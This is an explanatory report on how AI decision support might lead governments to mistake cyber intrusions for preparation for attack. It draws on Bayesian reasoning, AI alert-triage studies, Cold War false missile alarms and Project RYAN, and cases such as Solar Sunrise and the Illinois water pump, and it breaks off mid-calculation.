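# Risks of AI decision support misreading adversary intrusions as preparation for attack

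## How an intrusion becomes a judgement about intent

States break into one another's computer networks to steal secrets, to look for threats against themselves and to prepare to disrupt those networks in a war. The early stages of an intrusion (any unauthorised access to a network) look much the same whatever its purpose, so a government that discovers one has to infer the purpose from partial evidence. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now give some of that work to AI decision support, which is software that sorts, summarises or interprets evidence, or recommends action, for a human decision-maker. Such software could make a government more likely to mistake spying, crime or an accident for preparation for attack, and the government's response could then make a crisis worse.

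### From a login to a response

In an invented case, two neighbouring states are a week into a dispute over a strait. On Tuesday night, monitoring software at a container port flags a login to the network that controls the cranes. The account belongs to a maintenance contractor who was asleep at the time. On Wednesday, the security agency traces the login to a rented server that hackers working for the neighbouring state used two years earlier. On Thursday, its analysts consider what the intruder wants. The port handles military cargo, so the neighbour may only be monitoring shipments. It may want a way to stop the cranes in a future war, or it may plan to stop them on Saturday, when a brigade is due to ship out. The analysts think the Saturday plan is most likely, and write that the neighbour is "probably" preparing to disrupt the port. On Friday morning, a minister reads a one-line summary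 that omits "probably", and has to choose between cutting the intruder off, protesting, putting forces on alert and attacking the neighbour's networks first.

The chain from intrusion to response has five steps: detection, attribution (judging who carried out the intrusion and on whose behalf), inference of intent, statement of confidence, and response. Some steps are harder than others. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) separates the basic questions of intelligence analysis (who, what, when and where) from the more advanced ones (why, how and what next). Detection and attribution mostly answer the basic questions. Inferring intent means answering why and what next, and the contractor's stolen password provides very little evidence about either.

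A mistake at one step can be corrected at a later one. Criminals also rent servers, so someone on Thursday might have asked whether a ransom gang was now using this one. If the analysts were wrong but the minister only disconnected the crane network, the harm would be some lost loading time. Officials also sometimes respond before they have judged intent. In Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan recalls a journalist asking Ash Carter, then US defence secretary, what Russian intruders in Pentagon networks had been after. Carter replied, in essence, that he did not know, but that getting them out fast was the priority.

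### Why the early steps look alike

Invading troops are easy to tell from spies because they come in numbers with heavy weapons, while spies work alone or in small groups, lightly armed if at all. Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, points out that neither difference carries over to computer networks. He divides a cyber operation into identification of a target, penetration, presence, exploitation and harm, and spies and saboteurs both need to find the target, get in and stay in. Both also gain from being in as many systems as possible, so the number of machines affected does not reveal intent. Even damage is a poor sign of intent, because an intruder who only wants to read files may still weaken the anti-virus software or install a back door to reach them. Malware that gives its controller administrator rights allows both copying and deletion.

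| Purpose of the intrusion | What the intruder might want in the port | Evidence that would help to tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Cargo lists and sailing times | Data leaving the network in quantity |
| Defensive scouting | Signs that the port's government routes its own hacking through these machines | Interest in hacking tools and their operators |
| Pre-positioning | A way to stop the cranes if war ever comes | Access kept up for a long time, with little taken |
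| Imminent attack | The cranes stopped on Saturday | Destructive code with a trigger set, and military movements outside the network |
| Crime | A ransom | A demand for money |

Most of the evidence in the right-hand column arrives late or not at all. *Shape or Deter?* (Godefrey, 2022), a British government analyst's article in a CIA journal, describes the same difficulty when the victim is a defence manufacturer. The intruder may be stealing data, trying to interfere with the weapons, or creating access for later. Godefrey adds that loose vocabulary adds to the difficulty. Policymakers widely called the theft of security-clearance records from the US Office of Personnel Management a cyber attack, although American intelligence officials had publicly identified it as espionage.

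The most important distinction in a crisis is between pre-positioning and imminent attack. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a network so as to be able to disrupt it later. Preparation for attack, in the sense that should alarm the minister, means steps a state takes because it has decided on an attack or expects one soon. Pre-positioning alone does not show that a state has reached that point. Unlike a missile, which is built at home and launched when needed, a cyber weapon usually has to fit one particular system, and fitting it requires reconnaissance inside that system, sometimes over years. A state that wants the option in a war ten years off may therefore have to start now. The United States reportedly did this in Iranian networks under a plan called Nitro Zeus, meant for a conflict that might follow if nuclear negotiations failed. It never carried the plan out. Buchanan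 says in the Defense One interview that if Iran had found the preparations, it would have had trouble knowing whether they were a deterrent for later or a sign of attack.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this kind of problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. One of its examples is the British navy between the world wars. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large also threatened any country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whatever Britain intended.

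Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether others can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Combining these conditions gives four possible worlds. Where defence has the advantage and the postures can be told apart, states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. He calls the world where attack has the advantage and the postures look the same "doubly dangerous", because even a state content with the status quo buys the weapons an aggressor would buy and has reason to strike first.

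Intrusions seem to fit Jervis's worst case, in which offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures are hard to tell apart. Buchanan finds near-universal agreement that offence has the advantage in cyberspace. Even if that belief is mistaken, it could still be dangerous. Jervis thinks that European leaders before 1914 wrongly believed their technology favoured offence, and that this mistake helped to bring on the war. He also argues that the dilemma is milder for a state that can survive a surprise, because it need not act on the first ambiguous sign of menace. For the port, a way of working the cranes by hand might therefore help the minister's judgement on Friday more than another intelligence report would.

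Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* extends the argument to intrusions, which can serve both defence and attack. Governments break into foreign networks to learn about threats against them, as the US National Security Agency did when it broke into computers that Chinese operators were using for their own intrusions. A state that discovers an intrusion has to guess its purpose, and the guess is likely to depend on how much it trusts the intruding state, how critical the network is and how threatening it finds intrusions in general. The result can be inadvertent escalation, in which a state escalates a conflict through an act it did not expect others to see as escalatory.

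### What the software does at each step

AI is used at the detection stage to sort alerts. Teams that watch large networks receive tens of thousands a day, nearly all of them harmless. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts to dismiss or pass on, 225 of them from a staged attack. They tried five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning, and every one missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. In a typical failure, the agent searched the logs, found nothing and treated the empty result as a reason to close the case. The researchers then built a system that missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, in which one agent challenges another's proposed decision and a third demands stronger evidence before dismissing an alert.

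*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports much better figures for a single model, GPT-5, which sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one test and 34 of 35 in another. But half the alerts in the larger set were real attacks, a share no working security team would see, and the smaller set held only five real attacks, of which the model caught four. Tsegai and colleagues' study was also limited, since almost all its attack alerts came from web-server scanning in one scenario. The two studies give little reason to think that alert-sorting leans towards false alarms, and if anything the errors lean towards missed attacks. A missed attack could still lead to a later misreading, because an intruder the software overlooked for a year may be discovered during a tense week and seem connected to the tensions.

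Armed forces care about both missed detections and false positives. General Maria Barrett, then head of US Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop that the prototype of Panoptic Junction, an AI monitoring system, had missed only unsuccessful attacks or behaviour that could be classed as benign. One aim of the year-long pilot that followed was to reduce false positives.

The software supports judgements about attribution and intent by combining evidence from different sources, a process called fusion. It can match the server behind the port login to records of older intrusions, and set the match beside satellite pictures or intercepted messages. A human still reads the result, but the software has selected what is in it. Lieutenant General William Hartman of US Cyber Command told a congressional hearing, as quoted in The Watch, that the aim is to "identify the most important data that our analysts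 need to look at". If the program ranks the two-year-old link to the neighbour's hackers high and omits that the server is for rent, the analysts start with one-sided evidence against the neighbour.

Some researchers want language models to infer an attacker's strategy directly from network logs. Hans, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, tested this on data from an exercise in which security professionals spent two days breaking into a simulated company. They compared the model's reading of the logs with one based on the intruders' own notes. For early phases visible from outside, such as reconnaissance, the model picked up more than 90% of what the notes contained. The rate dropped sharply for later phases and for activity inside individual machines, and the logs showed less persistence, remote control and removal of data than the notes did. This limits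 the method's use for inferring intent, because the model did best on the stages common to all intruders and worse on some of those that would suggest spying, such as the removal of data. The exercise also could not show whether the method can distinguish spying from attack, since all the participants had the same assignment.

A person or an AI system attaches a level of confidence to a finding when writing it down. The finding may take the form of a warning score, a single number that combines many indicators of how close an adversary is to attacking, or it may be written as prose. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements and flag trends for them, but would not do their thinking. He also said that the agency had used AI to generate an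 intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes a report with no human involvement. In both accounts, a language model now helps write the sentences in which a word like "probably" may be included or left out.

Some tools span nearly the whole chain. US Army Cyber Command has added an AI workflow engine, NimbusAI, and a conversational interface, GuardianGPT, to the platform it uses to defend its networks. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article from the command itself, describes them as turning raw network data into briefings for commanders, and lists counter-attack options among the things a commander needs at once. In it, an officer who works on the platform says that soldiers can move from digging for threats to "assessing an already-identified threat". Defenders gain speed they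 need, but a tool that carries data from sensor to briefing also removes some of the chances people have to question the data. Each time the port case passed from one person to another, somebody had a chance to ask about the rented server. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security practitioners' views on language models, found over-reliance to be a central concern. The underlying habit, which psychologists call automation bias, is to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

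### Two errors, and the arithmetic behind them

The analysts at the port could infer hostility too readily, settling on a Saturday attack when the evidence fits espionage equally well. They could also state their conclusion too confidently, writing "almost certainly" where the evidence supports "possibly". These errors are easy to confuse, but a system can make either without the other. A system that treats every stolen password as evidence of an attack plan, but labels each finding a weak guess, infers hostility too readily without being overconfident. If a system correctly ranks attack as the most likely explanation but reports 95% where 60% was warranted, its only error is overconfidence.

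Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far evidence should move a judgement. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The hypothesis is that the neighbour is about to attack the port. The prior odds are the probability that an attack is coming divided by the probability that none is, before anyone considers the login. They start from the base rate, which is the share of such intrusions that occur when an attack is imminent, and the dispute over the strait is a fair reason to raise them. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the login if an attack is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds once the login is taken into account.

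Spies and saboteurs both steal contractors' passwords, so the likelihood ratio for the login is close to one, and the odds should hardly move. The login's location may be more informative. Jervis observes that states are alarmed by actions with no innocent use, such as a rival developing transport facilities that have no commercial value. A crane controller similarly holds few secrets worth stealing, so finding an intruder there is decent evidence that the intruder is interested in disruption rather than cargo lists. It is much weaker evidence that an attack is planned for Saturday rather than for some war in the 2030s, because a patient intruder would be in the same place. An analyst or model that treats evidence of an interest in disruption as evidence of an imminent attack has inferred hostility too readily. Jervis warns that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states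 underestimate how much they threaten others.

Fusion software can make a related mistake by counting the same fact twice. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for separate items of evidence is valid only if the items are independent given the hypothesis. If two reports on the neighbour's plans both come from the same intercepted message, multiplying in both ratios will make the odds too high, even if each ratio is sound.

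An analyst is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the findings they give 70% confidence turn out to be true. Calibration alone does not make a source useful. A program that gave every intrusion the base rate of attack would be well calibrated but would not help the minister judge a particular intrusion. Measuring calibration also requires many cases with known outcomes. Alert-sorting supplies thousands, but intrusions followed by an actual attack on a country's infrastructure are so rare that nobody can check directly whether a system's "80% likely to attack within days" proves right about 80% of the time.

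### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI system mistaking an intrusion for preparation for attack. This is limited reassurance, because governments keep their assessments of intrusions secret and a false alarm caught in time would leave little public trace. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes the nearest known case, which involved a ship rather than an intrusion. During the war with Iran, an AI-assisted report circulated in the US military wrongly stated that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

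## Warning computers in the Cold War, 1979 to 1983

Governments have released far more about false warnings of nuclear attack than about misread intrusions. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers several times showed missiles that did not exist, and the officers on duty came to doubt each alarm within minutes. These were failures of detection. In the same years the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, was working on the later step of inferring intent. It was trying to work out whether the United States meant to launch a surprise attack, which radar could not show. None of these systems used AI in today's sense, but the KGB's computer model comes closest to AI decision support because it combined thousands of facts about an adversary into a measure of danger.

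### Missiles that were not there

On 9 November 1979, test data leaked into the live warning system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, and its screens showed a mass Soviet raid. The system automatically passed the warning to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the raid was simulated, so they began the alert procedure. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the president was not aboard.

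In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected nothing. The satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors had not registered any launches either. Brown wrote that the officers judged the warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

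Six or eight minutes was a large part of the time available, since a missile from the Soviet Union took about half an hour to arrive and one from a submarine could take much less. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute from calling the president when his military assistant phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. In Gates's account, the assistant had earlier reported 2,200 missiles. That number seems more likely to come from a different fault in June 1980, so Gates may have confused the two incidents.

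Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the air force's chief of staff that after four months of tests his investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it, although press reports blamed a NORAD staff member for loading a training tape by mistake.

Engineers traced the fault of June 1980 to a chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Harold Brown to Carter, describes what followed. Within two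 minutes, bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display also began to show 200 missiles, and a little later it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. The Strategic Air Command stood its crews down after about half an hour.

The duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the start. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, gives three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screen, which got its data by another route, showed no missiles. On 6 June, NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault when it recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

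Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to starting a nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, held that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators' conclusion better fits what happened inside the command posts, where officers routinely doubted warnings. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America, none of which turned out to be an attack.

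The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, is less reassured, because officials might have reacted more drastically if relations had been worse that week or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the same moment. The second possibility was realistic. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet submarine fired four missiles for training, and senior officers held a conference because one seemed to be heading towards the United States. If the chip had failed during that launch, the sensors would have detected real missiles.

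### Petrov's doubts

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because the error began with a sensor. A satellite in the Oko early-warning system picked up sunlight reflecting off cloud tops, and, according to RFE/RL, the program that should have filtered out such reflections failed. The computer showed one missile launch from the United States and, within minutes, four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the satellites' command centre south of Moscow. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction.

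Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs why Petrov nevertheless told his superiors the alarm was false. The operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense autumn, and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. The system had also been in full service for only nine months and was known to make mistakes. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he decided less than five minutes after the alarm began and describes his decision as largely a guess. According to Physics Today, ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, also showed nothing.

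Two of Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning were unrelated to the satellite. He thought an attack was unlikely, and he considered what a real one would look like. An officer who believed that Washington was waiting for a chance to attack would have had less reason to doubt the same report of five launches.

Podvig thinks the popular claim that Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war is "somewhat exaggerated". The computer had already sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and three more command centres stood between Petrov and any decision, the last at the General Staff. Soviet planners had considered and rejected launching missiles on a warning alone. Their procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Before then, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which connected the system for sending launch orders but did not launch anything.

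Other evidence suggests that Soviet officers did not simply obey their machines. When a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, only one complied. Podvig still does not dismiss Petrov's call as unimportant, writing in a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm. He also notes that the satellites' designers were especially proud of having computers rather than people make the assessment.

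### Project RYAN

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The National Security Archive (2018) published the speech from KGB archives in Ukraine. The effort to collect intelligence on such preparations became known as Project RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

Much of what outsiders know about how Operation RYAN worked day to day comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. By his account, Moscow sent the London station a list of signs to look for. Officers were to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings after hours, watch bankers and church leaders, and find out whether blood banks were paying donors more, although British donors were unpaid. Each sign had some logic, since a government about to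 start a nuclear war probably would work late and stock up on blood, but ministries also work late for routine reasons such as budgets.

Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow required it. Such a rule destroys most of a report's value as evidence. Suppose an officer free to use his judgement would report lit windows on 50% of evenings before an attack and on 5% of ordinary evenings. His report then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If he must report lit windows whenever he sees them, he might do so on 60% of evenings before an attack and 50% of ordinary ones, and the ratio falls to 1.2. An analyst in Moscow who still treats the report as a considered judgement will be far too alarmed. Andropov made this likely by instructing officers not to miss an attack without giving them any reason to worry about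 false alarms.

The KGB also had a computer model. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA historical study, traces the start of the war scare to an estimate that the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate prepared in early 1981 with a program several years old. The fullest American account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015. It describes a special KGB unit that ran a program called VRYAN, which measured the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power between the two sides. The program was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that striking first might be justified. According to the review, as quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, VRYAN had a "database of over 40,000 weighted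 elements".

The program's weak point was its reliance on the assumption that the United States might be inclined to attack once it had decisive superiority. KGB analysts took this as given, according to a 1988 US intelligence estimate quoted by the advisory board. The program could therefore treat any measured decline in Soviet strength as an increase in danger. However accurate the 40,000 elements were, they could not test the assumption, because the United States would have had much the same economy and missiles whether or not it was planning an attack. The 1988 estimate adds that the model's results may have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. That urgency led headquarters to demand more signs of attack preparations from its stations abroad, which then reported more.

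### Three signs, one cause

RYAN's list also invited the kind of double counting that fusion software can fall into. Suppose an analyst in Moscow begins by thinking that the chance of an attack is one in a thousand, which is odds of 1 to 999. London reports that the lights are on late at the Ministry of Defence, that the car park is full at midnight and that there are extra guards on the gate. Each of these is ten times as probable if an attack is coming as if it is not. If the three are independent, the analyst can multiply:

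1/999 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000/999

The odds are now about even, so the probability of an attack has gone from 0.1% to about 50%.

But a single late-night exercise could account for all three, since the people who keep the lights on also park their cars and need guards. The analyst therefore has to work out each new ratio given the signs already counted:

combined ratio = ratio for lights × ratio for cars, given the lights × ratio for guards, given the lights and cars

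If the lights, cars and guards always come together, whether the cause is an exercise or an attack, the second and third terms are both 1:

1/999 × 10 × 1 × 1 = 10/999

That is a probability of about 1%. The analyst who multiplied all three has overestimated the probability of an attack by a factor of fifty, although every report from London was true. Most real cases lie in between, and the analyst will rarely know where.

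The same reasoning explains why the missile alarms collapsed so quickly. In June 1980 the false numbers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon came from one faulty device, so the second screen did not confirm the first. The satellites and radars were close to independent, because satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars detect an echo from the missile. Hart and Goldwater describe this combination as a fundamental feature of the warning system. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars would each miss one mass raid in a hundred, and that both are nearly always quiet when there is no raid. If both are quiet, the odds of a raid fall by a factor of about 10,000.

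### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. A single exercise can produce many warning signs at once. Some Soviet officials feared that the West would use an exercise as cover for a real attack, so to them the exercise was itself a warning sign rather than a reassuring explanation for the others.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the Soviet Union responded with military and intelligence measures previously seen only in real crises, including a heightened alert for its air forces in East Germany and Poland. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US air force in Europe. Soviet aircraft had stopped flying for a week, which he said "could always be explained". Then,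 on 9 November, photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base. Perroots recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness in response. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* notes that the Soviet alert ended when the exercise did.

Like the KGB, Perroots had to judge whether the preparations he saw were defensive. If he had recommended a matching alert, Soviet observers would have seen NATO aircraft arming during an exercise they already distrusted. The board thought that he and his fellow officers had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", since nobody had told them that Soviet thinking about a surprise attack might have changed.

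The board was harsher on the analysts in Washington. Two national estimates in 1984 stated strongly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and treated their statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board thought the Soviet fear was probably real, but it mainly criticized the estimates for overconfidence. American agencies knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions, and the estimates explained away the facts that did not fit. For questions this grave, the board wanted analysts to give each major explanation separate weights for its probability and for the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. An unlikely explanation could then still affect what the government did. A provocative exercise might raise the risk of war if Soviet leaders really were afraid, while little would be lost by holding a quieter one if they were only pretending.

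The KGB appears to have been too quick to infer hostility. According to the board, the American analysts were too confident that the Soviets were feigning fear. The board concluded that in 1983 the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

Analysts and historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders really feared a surprise attack. A CIA analysis from December 1983, described by the National Security Archive, held that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. According to an estimate from December 1987, some Soviet leaders had become more worried, but the top leaders generally did not see a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect. Another estimate a year later noted that they had not taken some of the precautions such a fear would have required. The historian Simon Miles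 has argued from East European archives that the war scare is largely a myth and that the Soviet side knew Able Archer was an exercise. The National Security Archive (2015) takes the opposite view and quotes a description of the whole debate as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis".

The echo-chamber charge is about dependent evidence. If several accounts of Soviet panic all go back to Gordievsky, they should count as one. The board said it had a variety of sources, and it also admitted that part of its confidence came from information analysts had lacked in 1984. The evidence for unusual Soviet military measures is fairly strong. It is weaker on what Soviet leaders believed, and weaker still on whether they came close to ordering a strike. An air force that arms some fighters during its rival's nuclear exercise may just be taking precautions. RYAN was flawed however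 this dispute is resolved, because a reporting rule that encourages false alarms is bad even if leaders dismiss them.

### Satellites, radars and intruders

In the invented case of the port, the security agency has no equivalent of the radar. It has a login, some network records and perhaps a sample of the intruder's code, all from the same break-in. One stolen password may cause ten alerts, and an intruder who gains enough control can alter the records. Independent evidence of the neighbour's purpose has to come from elsewhere, such as an intercepted order or the movement of troops. RYAN set out to collect this sort of evidence, and an agency that looks for it in a tense week can easily repeat the KGB's mistakes.

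Within half an hour, explosions or their absence also show whether a missile alarm was real. Doubt about a hidden intruder's purpose can last for years. If the predicted date passes without an attack, the analysts who expected one may decide that the adversary has postponed it, and the intruder's continued presence will seem to support their prediction. The KGB went on looking for signs of a surprise attack well after 1983, although no attack had come.

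Intrusions unfold more slowly than missile attacks, so nobody has to decide what a login means in six minutes. But the slower pace also removes a safeguard. Soviet commanders could wait for explosions because they expected enough of their missiles to survive to retaliate, and the explosions would have been unmistakable. A government that waits for proof of an intruder's purpose may get it only once the attack has begun, for example when port cranes stop working.

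Petrov's distrust of a new and faulty system helped him reach the right answer, but Harold Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Users of an AI system that has sorted a port's alerts correctly for several years will have had little practice in doubting it, even though its record covers only detection and not judgements of intent.

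## Teenage hackers and harmless logins taken for foreign attacks

False alarms about intrusions have brought nobody as close to war as the missile alarms did, but they took much longer to clear up. In 1998 the Pentagon suspected Iraq of break-ins that teenagers had carried out. In 2011 an intelligence centre in Illinois reported a contractor's login as a Russian attack on a water pump. At the end of 2016 American officials and journalists mistook a laptop's contact with a suspect internet address for a Russian penetration of the power grid. None of these cases involved modern AI, although the last one started with an automated match against a government list. People made the worst mistakes after detection, when they had to decide who was behind an event and what it meant.

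### Solar Sunrise

On the first Monday of February 1998, warnings began appearing on screens at the US Air Force's network monitoring centre in San Antonio, Texas. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the analysts were used to hundreds of suspicious entries a day, but these followed a pattern. They seemed to come from Harvard, then from institutions in Utah and Texas, and they exploited the same hole in the Solaris operating system. The Pentagon had told its administrators in December to close the hole, but many had not.

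According to an FBI memo of 12 February 1998, the intruder in the case investigators called Solar Sunrise compromised at least eleven military systems. The intruder's routine was to get in with tools copied from a University of Maryland site, install a program to capture passing traffic, make a back door and then patch the original hole.

The United States was meanwhile gathering forces in the Persian Gulf because Iraq had closed several sites to UN weapons inspectors. According to the National Security Archive, officials suspected Iraq because the break-ins hit one military system after another and came to light just as some 2,000 Marines were preparing to deploy. Part of the trail also ran through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, testified that the intruders had reached logistics, administration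 and accounting systems, which the armed forces need to deploy troops. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton early on that the break-ins might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq.

Hamre had good reason not to infer from the simple tools that the intruders were amateurs, since a government's hackers could do serious damage with the same tools. Eight months earlier, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, teams from the US National Security Agency had played the adversary using ordinary computers and widely available hacking programs. They showed that they could disrupt major military commands and cut off power in several cities.

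The evidence against Iraq was still weaker than it looked. Officials knew when they had noticed the intruders, but the break-ins may have started earlier. Norberg reports in *How teens tapped into Pentagon* that the boys were suspected of using two small Californian internet companies for their break-ins since mid-January, some weeks before the red flags in San Antonio. The trail also passed through Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. An intruder who goes through that many countries will often pass through one that matters in a current crisis, and Emirnet stood out because officials already had Iraq in mind. The link was some evidence of Iraqi involvement, since an Iraqi operator would have been more likely than a Californian to use Emirnet.

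Hamre's view changed fairly quickly. He told the Pentagon's news service, in Kozaryn's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (1998), that after about a week officials thought it was "probably hackers", but that the overseas element kept them from being sure. Investigators did not settle the question until late February. They needed a court order to trace the intruders past each provider, and they sought nine. To keep the intruders online, investigators steered them towards machines already compromised and let them download worthless files.

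Investigators traced the intrusions to a house in Cloverdale, California. The intruders were two 16-year-olds mentored by Ehud Tenebaum, an Israeli teenager who called himself the Analyzer. MIT News' *Two boys in California break into PSFC computer* says that FBI agents searched the boys' homes and reportedly caught one of them entering a Pentagon computer.

The published accounts describe only defensive measures during those weeks. The Pentagon set up a crisis team, put staff on 24-hour shifts and cleaned up its machines. If it had struck back at the most suspicious computer on the route, it would have hit a company in a friendly country. In May, Clinton formally established a National Infrastructure Protection Center, where the FBI, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies would investigate such cases together.

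Officials handled Solar Sunrise fairly well, from detection to response. Their suspicion about who was behind the break-ins and why was wrong, but they described it as a suspicion and kept looking for the intruders. It helped that the break-ins did no serious damage. If the logistics systems had started to fail while the Marines were loading, Hamre would have had far less time than the three weeks he had.

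### The Illinois water pump

On 8 November 2011, an employee of the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois, noticed problems with the system that controlled its pumps, one of which had burnt out. The records showed an earlier login from an internet address in Russia, and on 10 November the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center circulated a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". ICS-CERT, the federal team that handled incidents in industrial control systems, summarised the claims in its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011). An intruder using the Russian address had supposedly switched the system on and off until the pump failed. The state centre also believed that the intruder had stolen passwords from the system's supplier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs US pours water on the idea* explains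 that this raised the fear that other utilities were exposed.

Joe Weiss, a specialist in control-system security, obtained the report and summarised it on his blog. Newspapers picked it up within days, and The Day's *Illinois water plant targeted by overseas hackers* described what might be the first reported malicious cyber attack on a critical computer system in the United States. But a Department of Homeland Security spokesman, quoted by Krebs on Security (2011), said there was "no credible corroborated data" indicating a risk to critical infrastructure.

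ICS-CERT learned of the state centre's report on 16 November, six days after it went out. It asked for the evidence and received a log file that did not support the report. A federal team then interviewed staff at the plant, inspected the equipment and collected more records. On 23 November, ICS-CERT announced that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion and no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia. It wrote that the state centre had worked from "raw, unconfirmed data".

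The login did come from Russia. The Associated Press (2011) found that it was made by Jim Mimlitz, a contractor from near St Louis who had helped to set up the control system. He was on holiday in Russia with his family that June when someone from the water district rang his mobile phone and asked him to check some data, so he logged in. When the pump failed five months later, investigators assumed that a hacker had stolen his password. None of them rang him, whereas the agency in the invented port case knew that its contractor had been asleep. Datamation's *Illinois Water Pump Problems Weren’t Caused by Russian Hackers* (2011) quotes Mimlitz as saying that one phone call would have cleared it up.

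The analysts in Illinois were working backwards from a failure, and anyone who does that with months of records is likely to find something odd. Suppose that unusual but harmless logins turn up at random at such a utility, twice a year on average. The chance that at least one falls within a given five-month period is then

1 − e^(−5/6) ≈ 57%

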